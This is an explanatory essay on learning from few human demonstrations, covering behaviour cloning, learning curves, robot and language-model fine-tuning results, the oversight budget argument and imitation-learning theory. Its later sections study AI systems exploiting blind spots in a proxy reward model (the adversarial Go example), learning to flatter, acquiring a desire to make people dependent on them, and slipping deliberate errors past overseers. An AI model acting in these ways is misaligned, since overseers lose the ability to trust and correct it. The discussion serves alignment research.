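# Learning from few human demonstrations, and whether it gets easier as AI models improve

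## What imitation learning is and how its sample efficiency is measured

Imitation learning trains an AI system from recordings of an expert doing a task. Training adjusts the system until it does roughly what the expert did in similar situations, without giving it a score or reward. Engineers have used the method for self-driving cars since the 1980s, and later used it for helicopters, robot arms and video games. Developers of language models use a version of it on text. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) explain its practical appeal in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* In many domains, it is simple to show the desired behaviour but hard to design a numerical reward that would produce it. For example, most people can pick up a cup, but few could write a formula for a good grasp.

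A person has to provide each demonstration, though. That takes seconds for cups, but it can take a professional a full working day for a legal brief or a building design. So it matters how few demonstrations a learner needs (its *sample efficiency*), and whether that number falls as AI models improve. Researchers use "more sample-efficient" in at least three senses, and the same model can meet one of them but not another.

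### From recordings to a policy

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026), a cheap robot arm has to pick up a green felt ball and drop it in a basket within 30 seconds, leaving two red balls alone. To record an example, an operator moved a second arm by hand and the robot arm followed, while software stored the scene 30 times a second. Each complete recording is a *demonstration*. Cowling's demonstrations averaged 17 seconds, or 514 frames. Each frame pairs a situation (two camera images and six joint positions) with an action (six target positions for the joints).

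A *policy* is the rule a system uses to pick its next action from what it has seen so far. Here the policy is a neural network that takes in images and joint positions and outputs a short sequence of joint targets.

The simplest way to get from demonstrations to a policy is *behaviour cloning*, which treats every frame as an exercise with a known answer: given this situation, predict what the expert did. Suppose there are $n$ demonstrations of $H$ steps each, and write $x_h^i$ for the situation at step $h$ of demonstration $i$ and $a_h^i$ for the expert's action there. In the most basic version, which Foster and colleagues set out, behaviour cloning searches the available policies for the one that disagrees with the expert least often:

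$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{I}\{\pi(x_h^i) \neq a_h^i\}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match. Joint angles rarely match exactly, so researchers replace the mismatch count with a graded penalty, such as the squared distance between the predicted and recorded actions, or the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the recorded action.

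There is no ball and no basket in that formula. A policy can do well by it and still be useless, as Cowling discovered. The recordings opened with a stretch, typically just under three seconds, in which the operator had not yet moved. One of the four types of policy in the study, after training on these recordings, never got the arm going in 106 of 110 test runs. Cowling cut the idle opening out and retrained, and the arm then failed to start in only 15 of 150. The network had probably learnt that the correct action in the starting position is to stay there, which is what the recordings showed. (Mistakes can also compound, since each one takes the arm further from anything the operator recorded.)

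### The same procedure on text

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. In *pretraining*, developers train the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, without targeting a particular task. *Fine-tuning* then trains the same network further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Both stages change the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

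In *supervised fine-tuning* the chosen examples are prompts with expert answers, and the procedure is behaviour cloning. The situation is the prompt plus however much of the answer already exists. The action is the next token, the whole answer is the demonstration, and the model is the policy. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the quantity that training minimises, which comes to

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^*)}\Big[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x,\, y^*_{<t})\Big]$$

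where $x$ is the prompt, $y^*$ the expert's answer, $y^*_t$ its token number $t$, $y^*_{<t}$ the tokens before that one, and $\theta$ the weights. Training raises the probability of each token the expert wrote, given everything that came before it. This is the logarithmic penalty from the robot case, with tokens in place of joint targets. *Agentic Proposing* (2026) applies the same loss to AI agents, where a demonstration is a sequence of observations and actions and includes calls to software tools. The expert in that work is another AI model. Behaviour cloning runs the same way whoever produced the examples, though only human examples cost human time.

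A model can also use demonstrations without any change to its weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the language model GPT-3 an input containing worked examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case to complete. They called this *in-context learning*. Its effect lasts only while the examples stay in the input. A "zero-shot" score is what a model achieves with an instruction but no examples.

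### Showing and judging

An expert can also help by judging someone else's attempt at the task. The judgement may be a score, a comparison between two attempts, or written feedback on what went wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, states that imitation can teach anything a person can demonstrate, but not what a person can only judge. It also states that imitation can at best match the demonstrator. Learning from judgements need not have that limit, provided the judge can recognise work better than their own.

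A demonstration shows how the expert did the task, while an expert's judgement is usually about something the learner produced. Training on the learner's own outputs is called *on-policy training*. It requires many judgements, so developers often use a second model, called a *proxy reward model*, to predict the expert's judgements and do most of the scoring.

Judging work tends to be quicker than doing it, but it still takes a lot of expert time. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of AI systems, built for OpenAI from real work in 44 occupations. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and other professionals needed more than an hour to compare two finished pieces of work. Each AI model was graded with nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, which at an hour each is about 2,000 hours of expert time. Two experts agreed only 71% of the time, and an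 automated grader trained to stand in for them agreed with the experts 66% of the time. A comparison also conveys far less information than a demonstration, because it shows only which of two reports is better, while a demonstration provides a complete report.

### Reading a learning curve

To measure sample efficiency, researchers train the same learner on, say, 10, 20, 40 and 80 demonstrations, test each resulting policy on fresh cases, and plot success against the number of demonstrations to get a *learning curve*. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) defines the curve as an average over many possible training sets of each size, because any single set may be unusually good or bad. Researchers then read off the curve how many demonstrations the learner needed to reach a chosen level of success.

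*How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?* (Chand and Villa Floran, 2026) compares two models using a *data-efficiency multiplier*. (A VLA, or vision-language-action model, is a pretrained network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements.) The multiplier is $B/B'$, where $B$ is the number of demonstrations used to train a reference model and $B'$ is the smallest number with which the other model scores at least as well. On one set of simulated tasks, the model π0 succeeded 63.0% of the time after training on 50 demonstrations. Its successor, π0.5, reached 52.5% with 15 and 75.0% with 25, so $B'$ is 25 and the multiplier is 2. The true multiplier could be anywhere from 2 to about 3.3, because nobody tested π0.5 with numbers between 15 and 25.

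The multiplier is calculated at one target score and can change with the target. Other measures try to summarize the whole curve. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Je and Raffel, 2025) rescales performance so that the zero-shot score is 0 and the best attainable score is 1, then averages it over all training-set sizes up to 5,000. For one language model tested on 30 tasks, some tasks needed a few dozen examples and others needed thousands, so a sample-efficiency figure means little unless the task is named.

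Viering and Loog point out that averages do not show whether two curves cross. The curves crossed in Cowling's results on the green-ball task. With 12 demonstrations, π0.5, which comes pretrained on data from many robots, succeeded in 16 of 40 trials, while ACT, a much smaller network with no robot pretraining, succeeded in 1 of 40. With 100 demonstrations, π0.5 had 30 successes and ACT had 37. The gap at 12 demonstrations is far too large to be chance. The gap at 100 is only borderline evidence that ACT was better, but the pretrained model had clearly lost its advantage.

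### Three claims in one phrase

"Better models are more sample-efficient" can mean any of these:

- **Higher score:** given the same number of examples, the better model does better.
- **Fewer examples:** the better model needs less data to reach a fixed score.
- **Larger gain:** each added example improves the better model by more.

Published studies describe three kinds of improvement: a higher score from the same examples, the same score from fewer examples, and a larger gain from being given examples. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a larger language model reaches a lower error on the same amount of text and needs less text to reach a given error. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) uses "sample efficiency" to mean a lower error on the same data. Brown and colleagues observed that the gap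 between zero-shot scores and scores with examples often widens as models grow.

If both curves rise steadily and one stays above the other throughout, the model with the higher curve scores higher with the same number of examples and needs fewer examples to reach the same score. Either model could still have the larger gain. The following numbers are invented success rates for two imaginary models on one task.

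| Demonstrations | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 5% | 20% | 40% | 65% | 80% | 90% |
| Newer model | 50% | 60% | 68% | 74% | 78% | 80% |

Whether the newer model is more sample-efficient depends on the measure. With 20 demonstrations, the newer model succeeds 68% of the time and the older one 40%. To reach a 60% success rate, the newer model needs 10 demonstrations and the older one 40, a multiplier of 4. To reach 80%, the newer model needs 160 and the older one 80, a multiplier of one half, and the newer model never reaches 90%. The older model gains more from each increase in demonstrations, which matters when deciding whether to pay for another batch of recordings. Going from 20 to 40 demonstrations adds 25 percentage points to its success rate and 6 to the newer model's.

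The newer model gains little per example partly because it could already do half the task without any demonstrations, so a small gain isn't necessarily a bad sign. With no demonstrations, it already outperforms the older model given 20. The multiplier can't be calculated for that comparison because it would require dividing by zero.

These measures also disagree in real results. On the longest tasks that Chand and Villa Floran tested, π0.5 rose from 63.5% success with 25 demonstrations to 86.8% with 100, while π0 rose from 2.2% to 49.8%. π0.5 did much better on "higher score" and "fewer examples", but π0 gained twice as much in percentage points. The extra data also removed a larger share of π0.5's remaining failures, 64% against 49% for π0. "Larger gain" is therefore ambiguous, and any result about it should include the unit. In another example, from language models, *Post-Training Science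 for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) found that larger models ended with lower error after training on the same examples, but that the benefit of tripling the examples depended mostly on the dataset and little on the model's size.

When expert time is scarce, "fewer examples" is the claim that matters most, because examples are what the expert has to supply.

### What makes a model "better"

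*Capability* here means what a model can already do before it trains on the new task. Nobody can measure that in general, so studies use stand-ins: the model's size, the amount and kind of its pretraining, or its score on the task or some benchmark before it trains on the task. These are different measures, though they often rise together from one generation of models to the next.

A robot model's size, pretraining data and zero-shot performance don't always predict how many demonstrations it needs. Chand and Villa Floran found that π0.5 needed between a half and a fifth as many demonstrations as π0. Size would not have predicted this, because the two models have the same architecture and differ mainly in their pretraining. In NVIDIA's GR00T family of robot models, versions N1.6 and N1.7 have more pretraining data, more parameters in the part that produces movements, and better reported zero-shot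 performance than N1.5, but N1.5 did better on three of the four sets of tasks. With 25 demonstrations on the simplest tasks, N1.5 succeeded 44.8% of the time, N1.6 4.5% and N1.7 27.5%. These are single training runs in simulation, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

More pretraining can even make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that, after fine-tuning, a small language model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than a version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) reports that models scored similarly after fine-tuning even though they had differed substantially in how well they predicted text after pretraining.

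Measured sample efficiency also depends on how the model is fine-tuned. Cowling trained the same π0.5 model on the same 200 demonstrations in two ways. Adjusting 0.07% of the weights, through small add-on modules, gave 4 successes in 110 runs. Training the whole movement-producing part of the network gave 130 successes in 200 runs. Someone who tried only the add-on modules would have concluded that π0.5 learns almost nothing from 200 demonstrations.

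### Too few labels, or no reliable ones

Scalable oversight is the field that studies how to supervise capable AI. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, describe it as concerned with domains where human judgement is "unreliable or expensive", which are two different problems.

In the *scarcity problem*, humans can supply correct demonstrations or judgements, but only a few. For example, if a specialist needs seven hours to do a task properly, it is infeasible to collect ten thousand demonstrations of it.

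The *oversight problem* is that humans cannot reliably tell good outputs from bad ones at any affordable cost per output. Mallen and Belrose give the example of a long piece of AI-written software that may contain a subtle security hole. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) addresses the extreme case of systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

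That definition depends heavily on the word "affordable". Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that in the more central cases a person would eventually understand any given action of an AI system, but the system takes too many actions for anyone to spend that long on each. The boundary between the two problems therefore depends on sample efficiency. If a model can learn from 100 judgements what used to take 10,000, people can spend a hundred times as long on each judgement in the same total time, and can check some outputs that were previously too subtle. Needing fewer judgements does not help if even that much scrutiny would not reveal the security hole.

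## The argument that scarce human data matters less as models improve

Researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) have debated since at least 2022 how far developers can replace many human judgements with fewer, more careful ones. The amount of data matters because a developer that needs a lot has to hire many people, train them, check their work and guard against anyone who deliberately submits bad examples. If it needs only a little, its best people can argue over every example, and it might even consult the public about some of them.

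The optimistic answer runs roughly as follows:

1. A more capable model already has, from pretraining, more of the knowledge and skill that a new task requires, including a fair idea of what people would want.
2. Human examples and judgements therefore have less left to teach, so the model needs fewer of them to do a given task at a given level.
3. The total expert time that developers can pay for does not shrink at the same rate.
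4. Developers can therefore spend more time on each example or judgement, and the extra time makes it more accurate.
5. A few accurate examples train a capable model at least as well as many careless ones.

The conclusion is that the shortage of human data matters less as models improve, and the remaining question is whether people can judge the work correctly when they have plenty of time.

The argument assumes a model that learns what people show it.

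### Why a little data might be enough

Larger models tend to need fewer examples, especially after pretraining, which is the main empirical reason to expect the number to keep falling. Developers also have some flexibility in how they train. They can fine-tune in many rounds and save the careful, expensive data for the last few. They can let the model do most of the reasoning about which outputs would be good for people, and use human data only to anchor that reasoning. At the extreme, a model would learn from unlabelled data everything about how people evaluate work, and a handful of human examples would only have to establish that those evaluations are the target.

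For a model that fully understands it, a short instruction like "do what the user intends" could replace an enormous number of examples. Suppose a model can't tell which of a million equally likely rules its developer has in mind. Each ideal yes-or-no judgement eliminates half of the remaining rules, so 20 judgements find the right one ($\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 19.9$). If pretraining has already narrowed the possibilities to 16 rules, 4 judgements are enough. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* describes a similar real case, in which a model refrained from insider trading once it knew that this was against the rules.

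The same calculation shows why the number can't fall forever. As long as 16 equally likely rules remain, no learner of any size can be sure of finding the right one from fewer than 4 such judgements. Real judgements are sometimes wrong and rarely so well chosen, so the practical number is higher. (Theorists have proved formal lower bounds for particular kinds of learning.) Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs, also suggest a floor. For models trained from scratch they commonly take the form

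$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $L$ is the prediction error, $N$ the model's size, $D$ the amount of data, and the other symbols are positive constants. An infinitely large model gets rid of the middle term but not the last one, so reaching an error of $L^*$ still takes at least $(B/(L^*-E))^{1/\beta}$ units of data. The formula doesn't cover the fine-tuning of a pretrained model, so it can't tell anyone where the floor lies in that case.

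Learning from rewards needs much more data to begin with, because a reward may be a single number for an entire attempt. Systems that learn simple video games from scratch this way need tens or hundreds of millions of samples to play very well. Reducing 100 million samples by a factor of a thousand would still leave 100,000. Relying on the model's own understanding of human evaluation is also risky, because a model that can predict exactly how people will evaluate it is better placed to exploit the process. Withholding the details of the evaluation is not a lasting defence, since a smart enough model could infer most of them, so a cautious developer might prefer to pay for more human data.

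Developers could also buy more expert time. Around 2022, training a language model on human feedback took on the order of thousands of hours of people's time. If developers spent 1% of their total training costs on human data, they could probably afford more than a hundred times as many hours. But nobody knows at what scale misaligned models become dangerous, so the trend over the next few generations of models may matter more than the long-run limit.

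### Costly feedback before large language models

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had described the cost problem years earlier in Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, using the example of a system that answers questions. Developers can reuse a database of human answers to train any number of systems, but this training treats every answer unlike the human one as worthless and pushes the system to answer as a person would, even where it could do better. Scoring the system's own answers avoids both drawbacks, but those scores apply only to the system that produced the answers, so people have to keep supplying new scores as it changes.

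Christiano suggested training an evaluator to predict the human scores, asking people only about the most informative cases, and combining scarce feedback with plentiful ordinary data. He also wanted methods that would become more efficient as the underlying algorithms improved, which is an early version of the argument above.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained systems on Atari games and simulated robot movement using human comparisons between pairs of short clips. The systems needed human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions. A reward model scored the rest, so most of the reduction in human feedback depended on how well that model predicted people's preferences.

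### Buying judgement by the hour

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Shlegeris argues that the human labour a project can spend checking each action, its per-action budget, determines how subtle a problem overseers can catch. Shlegeris attributes much of the danger to early powerful systems that aren't much smarter than people. Shlegeris finds it implausible that such a system could do something dangerous that overseers would miss even if they spent the project's entire budget checking it, but much easier to imagine them missing it on an ordinary per-action budget.

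Suppose a developer can pay for 10,000 hours of expert time. A "label" below is any single human judgement.

| Labels the model needs | Expert time available for each |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6 minutes |
| 10,000 | 1 hour |
| 1,000 | 10 hours |
| 100 | 100 hours |

With this budget, a developer that needs only 1,000 comparisons could have five experts spend two hours each on every one. The budget is too small for 100,000 careful comparisons like those in GDPval, which take more than an hour each.

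In symbols, let $T$ be the total expert time, $n$ the number of labels an older model needs, and $m$ the newer model's data-efficiency multiplier. The newer model needs $n/m$ labels, so the time available for each is

$$t = \frac{mT}{n}$$

If it takes $\tau$ hours to judge an output reliably, the developer has time to do so whenever $\tau \le t$. Better sample efficiency therefore lets the developer reliably judge outputs with $\tau$ between $T/n$ and $mT/n$ as well. Suppose a reviewer needs 40 minutes to check a code change for a hidden security hole. With 100,000 labels to produce, the reviewer has six minutes per change and may well miss the hole. If the next model needs a tenth as many labels, the reviewer has an hour per change. The oversight problem then becomes a manageable scarcity problem, because 10,000 correct judgements are enough.

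Shlegeris thinks people often neglect the possibility that the best way to train early powerful models will be to buy far fewer labels at a far higher price. (Researchers have begun to test that trade-off in experiments on label cost.)

Greater sample efficiency will not solve some oversight problems. A developer can spend at most the whole budget, $T$, on one judgement, so an action that would take more than $T$ to judge stays out of reach. Extra time also has to make judgements better. If experts are right 60% of the time after one hour and still 60% after ten, the extra nine hours don't help. Shlegeris calls for research on how the quality of oversight varies with what people spend on it, and the argument depends heavily on the answer.

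Labels can also arrive too late, even when they are affordable. On-policy training works worse when labels are slow, because the model has changed by the time they come in. An AI agent that waits ten hours for permission to act isn't much use either. Better sample efficiency reduces the number of labels needed for training, but it doesn't reduce the number of actions a deployed system takes, and people may want to review those too.

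Finally, $\tau$ may rise along with $m$. Suppose the older model's work takes six minutes to judge, and the budget just covers 100,000 labels. The newer model needs a tenth as many labels, so the same budget allows an hour for each, but its work takes two hours to judge. The developer is worse off, despite the tenfold gain in sample efficiency. Alignment researchers have imagined an extreme version, in which a company raises a virtual child prodigy with a hundred teachers. The teachers could supervise the pupil very closely for years and might still miss a deliberate error once it was advising on nuclear weapons.

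### Perfect labels and unintended lessons

Even perfect labels don't determine what a model does in new situations, because many policies, some good and some bad, can fit the same data equally well. If the most sincere answer in every training example is also the most agreeable one, a model that flatters would fit the data as well as a sincere one. Cutting 10,000 labels to 100 could make this worse, because 100 labels would rule out fewer policies.

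A defender of the argument can answer that more of the same data wouldn't help either. Another 10,000 examples in which sincerity and agreeableness go together would not correct a model that has learned to flatter, whereas an expert who has ten hours for one example can construct a case where the sincere response is not the agreeable one. That seems right, provided somebody thinks of the distinction. When nobody does, the result depends on which interpretation the pretrained model defaults to, and a learning curve measured on familiar cases won't show which one that is.

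### Harder tasks need more specification

The argument assumes that the task stays the same as the model improves, but developers give better models harder and more specialised work. In Redwood Research's 2026 essay *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt considers an AI system that lobbies a government to reduce the risks from AI. The developer of such a system would have to decide how persuasive it may be, and whether that changes if a rival's system is already using superhuman persuasion. A developer who wants a system to summarise articles doesn't have to settle such questions.

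As models take on harder tasks, the amount a developer has to convey may grow faster than the model's ability to guess it. Suppose a simple task takes 20 ideal yes-or-no judgements to specify and a hard one takes 2,000. A model that can already fill in 95% of the hard task's specification still needs 100 judgements, five times as many as the simple task needs in total. Optimists can reply that specifications overlap. They would expect a model that has learnt what honesty requires in one profession not to have to relearn it from scratch in the next, and a general instruction to do what people intend to cover many tasks at once. Experiments would have to establish how much carries over.

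*Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* describes a common view that sample efficiency is not a concern, because a few thousand samples seem good enough in practice and developers could, in the limit, pay everyone to give feedback. Its author instead expects that all the available human labour will be too little to align AI systems robustly, even on simpler behaviour that people can judge competently. The essay doesn't estimate how much labour is available or how much is needed. Still, robust alignment has to hold in rare situations and under deliberate attacks, and ordinary examples are least informative about those.

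### When a model can exploit its judge

A proxy reward model can extend a small number of human judgements to many new cases, but it has blind spots, and a policy trained for high scores will tend to find them. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* shows how large these blind spots can be. The research team trained an adversary, a second AI system, to beat KataGo, a program stronger than the one that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The adversary could sample the moves KataGo was likely to make, but otherwise played by the normal rules. It won 94 games out of 100 against a superhuman version of KataGo, after training with 8% of the computing power used to train that version.

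One of its tricks was to get KataGo to build a large circular group of stones that looked safe but wasn't. Humans can learn the trick, and the amateur player Kellin Pelrine used it to beat KataGo. When the post appeared, neither the team nor KataGo's lead developer had managed to fix the weakness.

Greenblatt commented that this isn't a serious problem for training with human feedback. If people keep judging the policy's latest outputs, they will see each exploit and correct the reward model, which only has to be accurate for the outputs the current policy produces. Exploits therefore increase the amount of human data that training needs, but Greenblatt saw no strong reason to worry about that, given commercial incentives to improve sample efficiency.

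Adam Gleave, one of the Go researchers, mostly accepted this for the case where people can judge the outputs. At worst the policy would switch from one exploit to another, which is useless but probably not very dangerous. He worried that exploits could make the need for data grow exponentially instead of linearly, and not just multiply it by a constant. Suppose, for illustration, that a reward model has 20 separate weaknesses that a policy can combine freely. If one correction repairs one weakness everywhere, 20 corrections are enough. If people have to correct every combination separately, they need $2^{20}$, or about a million. With 10,000 expert hours, that is 500 hours per correction in the linear case and 34 seconds in the exponential one. A model with ten times the sample efficiency could cope with only about three more weaknesses in the exponential case, because $2^{3.3} \approx 10$.

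Nobody in the exchange had measured which kind of growth occurs. The Go result shows that a very capable system can still have a serious exploit, but it doesn't show how many human corrections would remove one. Gleave also suspected that training on human feedback seems more successful than it is, because people mostly hear about the tasks where it worked. A task that the pretrained model represents poorly might need far more data.

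One possible solution is a judge that detects when it can't judge an input reliably. Beren Millidge, in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), suggests that a reward model can treat anything it is uncertain about as bad. Gleave considered a similar judge that answers "I don't know" to suspicious inputs. He thought building one was plausibly easier than making the judge fully robust, but still a hard problem. It also requires a person or another system that can decide the cases the judge declines to judge.

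### Whether values carry over as well as skills

Better models might learn skills from little data without learning values equally well. Nate Soares argued in 2022, in *A central AI alignment problem*, that capabilities generalise better than alignment and that any workable plan will probably have to deal with this. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at Goodfire AI, explains why that might be so. If a model has picked up the false rule that answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with a 2, sooner or later its code will fail or its model of a bridge will give absurd results, and it can trace the fault and drop the rule. But if training in kindness has also given a model a desire to make people dependent on it, no failed program will expose that as a mistake. When the model reflects on the desire, it uses the values it has at the time, which include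 the desire.

If this is right, a model's sample efficiency on coding tasks is a poor guide to how many examples it takes to give it a value. It also raises the stakes for each label. Ten bad labels are 0.01% of a set of 100,000 and 1% of a set of 1,000. (Then again, experts with ten hours per label have a better chance of catching them.)

Millidge expects the reverse, because people discuss their values constantly and models therefore learn those values in pretraining with almost no extra effort. Millidge also argues that judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about, and cites as evidence that a working reward model can be a small component attached to a much larger network.

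Millidge's evidence is mostly about what a model has learned about human values, while the Goodfire essay is about the goals it ends up with. Human data is still needed to connect that knowledge to the model's behaviour. The optimistic argument holds only if a few examples are enough to do this, and I know of no estimate in either essay of how many are needed.

People would also have to notice if the connection came out wrong. In the discussion of *Will Capabilities Generalise More?*, John Wentworth argued that developers improve their feedback by looking for problems in the AI systems it produces, and that this search is unreliable because people often can't tell where things went wrong, even in hindsight. Alex Turner objected that feedback works by shaping how a model thinks, and that the resulting model need not pursue high scores at all. Another participant thought people are inconsistent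 mainly about borderline cases, and would reliably object to a catastrophe if they understood the plan that led to it. When work is hard to check, understanding the plan is the main difficulty.

### More capability, harder checking

Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research is about when people should hand AI systems virtually all the work of building safer successors, managing other risks and choosing a strategy. Much of that work is very hard to check. Greenblatt expects systems at roughly human-expert level to be easier to align for this work than more capable ones, because people can oversee them more easily on any given task. Beyond some level, then, more capability would make it harder to get faithful work on such tasks. Greenblatt guesses that this level isn't much above the minimum needed to hand over the work, but calls the claim uncertain because it depends on how training generalises.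 The claim also leaves out deliberate deception by the model, which Greenblatt treats as a separate problem.

Under the budget formula, Greenblatt's view would follow if $\tau$ eventually grows faster than $m$. Sample efficiency may help bring that about. Greenblatt points out that a system able to learn as efficiently as top human experts could train on far more data than anyone sees in a lifetime, and would probably become very superhuman in most domains. A developer would then need fewer expert hours, but the system would also produce work that experts can't check. Such learning might take too much compute to use widely, which would reduce the effect.

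AI assistance could bring $\tau$ back down if one model helps people find flaws in another's work. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* objects that this is circular until there is a first assistant known to be safe. Greenblatt hopes the first systems need only be good enough to make the next ones better. This approach depends mostly on the early systems, which people can still check and for which good sample efficiency would help most.

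### What the evidence would have to show

To settle this question, theoretical results would have to show how the minimum number of demonstrations depends on what the learner already knows, and how fast it grows as tasks get longer. A lower bound proved for a learner that starts from nothing may not hold for a pretrained one.

For language models, the useful experiment is to give models of different capability the same task and count the examples each needs to reach the same score. Researchers also need to separate the effect of a better model from that of a better training method, because a new method might reduce the number of demonstrations an old model needs by just as much. Robot experiments can test whether better models still need fewer demonstrations on physical tasks that were thinly covered in pretraining.

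To support the budget argument, an experiment would have to hold total expert time fixed and show that the best mix shifts towards fewer, more careful labels as models improve. The result would depend heavily on whether spending more time on each label made it more accurate. Experiments with mistaken supervisors, including those on weak-to-strong generalisation (training a strong model on a weaker one's labels), would have to show that the student does what the supervisor meant and doesn't reproduce the supervisor's errors. This would have to hold for consistent errors, since random ones tend to average out.

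AI developers' spending is harder to interpret. If they bought fewer human labels, that would fit the argument, but they might also have switched to labels from other models. If they bought more, they might only have moved on to harder tasks. A better test would compare the number of labels and the expert hours per label for the same task across several generations of models.

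## Theory: how many demonstrations a learner needs

Early theory implied that a learner's shortfall relative to the expert could grow with the square of the task's length, because each mistake can lead to situations that the expert never recorded. Later proofs avoid most of that growth, but only under assumptions that real tasks often break. In these proofs, the number of demonstrations needed depends on how many candidate policies the learner has to choose between. This may be a way to express mathematically the idea that a model with more prior knowledge needs fewer examples.

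### How small errors compound

A policy that learnt to drive from recordings of a careful driver will eventually steer slightly wrong. The car is then closer to the edge of the road than it ever was in the recordings, so the policy is more likely to make another mistake. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow quadratically with the length of the task.

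Suppose a task has $H$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the expert is *deterministic*, meaning it always takes the same action in the same situation. Let $\varepsilon_h$ be the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert at step $h$ if the expert chose every earlier action, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_h$ over all $H$ steps. Behaviour cloning tries to make $\varepsilon$ small.

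Until the first disagreement, the policy's run is identical to the expert's. The first disagreement therefore falls on step $h$ with probability at most $\varepsilon_h$. After that the policy may be in unfamiliar territory, and in the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 on each of the $H-h+1$ steps that are left. Writing $C$ for expected total cost and adding up over the steps gives

$$C(\hat\pi) - C(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{h=1}^{H} \varepsilon_h\,(H-h+1) \;\le\; H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\varepsilon_h \;=\; H^2\varepsilon$$

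A policy with a 1% chance of error at each step would average half a mistake over a 50-step run if its mistakes did no lasting harm, and about 10.9 if its first mistake made every later step wrong. Over 100 steps, the averages would be 1 and about 37. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the quadratic bound is tight, since on some tasks the performance gap between the policy and the demonstrator does grow with the square of the number of steps.

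### Asking about the learner's own mistakes

Ross and Bagnell's first remedy was to train a separate policy for every step, each on the situations that the earlier policies lead to. That is impractical for a drive with thousands of steps. DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), the method that Ross and colleagues introduced, trains a single policy:

1. Train a first policy on ordinary demonstrations.
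2. Let the current policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train the next policy on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best on fresh cases.

If the policy drifts towards the kerb, the next round of training includes the expert's advice on steering away from it. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the policy's error rate in the situations it reaches by itself, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is at most $uH\varepsilon$. If a driver can undo any bad turn of the wheel within three steps, $u$ is about 3, so a 1% error rate over 50 steps adds at most about 1.5 to the total cost. When a wrong action is irreversible,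 $u$ can be as large as $H$, and the bound is again quadratic in $H$.

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a racing game in which a policy that learnt only from recordings failed three or four times per lap, and more recordings did not fix this. With the same number of expert examples, DAgger quickly got close to zero failures.

The expert has to work differently, though. They must keep answering as the policy changes, and must choose steering angles for a car that they aren't steering. The guarantee also requires some single policy to match the expert across all the collected situations, including the bad ones. (Self-distillation, a practical on-policy method for language models, puts a copy of the model in the expert's place.)

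### Counting demonstrations instead of steps

The bound $H^2\varepsilon$ doesn't show how many demonstrations it takes to reach a given $\varepsilon$. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, summarise the older answer as a shortfall of order $H^2/n$ after $n$ demonstrations. Foster and colleagues improved on it in 2024. With $J$ for expected total reward and $\Pi$ for the set of candidate policies, or *policy class*, their bounds are

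$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \frac{H\log|\Pi|}{n} \quad\text{(deterministic expert)}$$

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; H\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}} \quad\text{(stochastic expert)}$$

where $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor. A *stochastic* expert may act differently on different occasions in the same situation. The bounds rest on these assumptions:

- $\Pi$ is finite, and the developer fixes it before seeing the demonstrations.
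- The expert's own policy is in $\Pi$. Theorists call this *realizability*.
- The demonstrations are complete, independent runs by the expert, and the recorded situation contains everything that the expert's choice depends on.
- Training finds the policy in $\Pi$ with the lowest total log loss, which is the logarithmic penalty used for language models.
- The learner faces the same environment, with the same mix of starting situations, as the expert did.
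- Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, so a whole run earns at most $H$.

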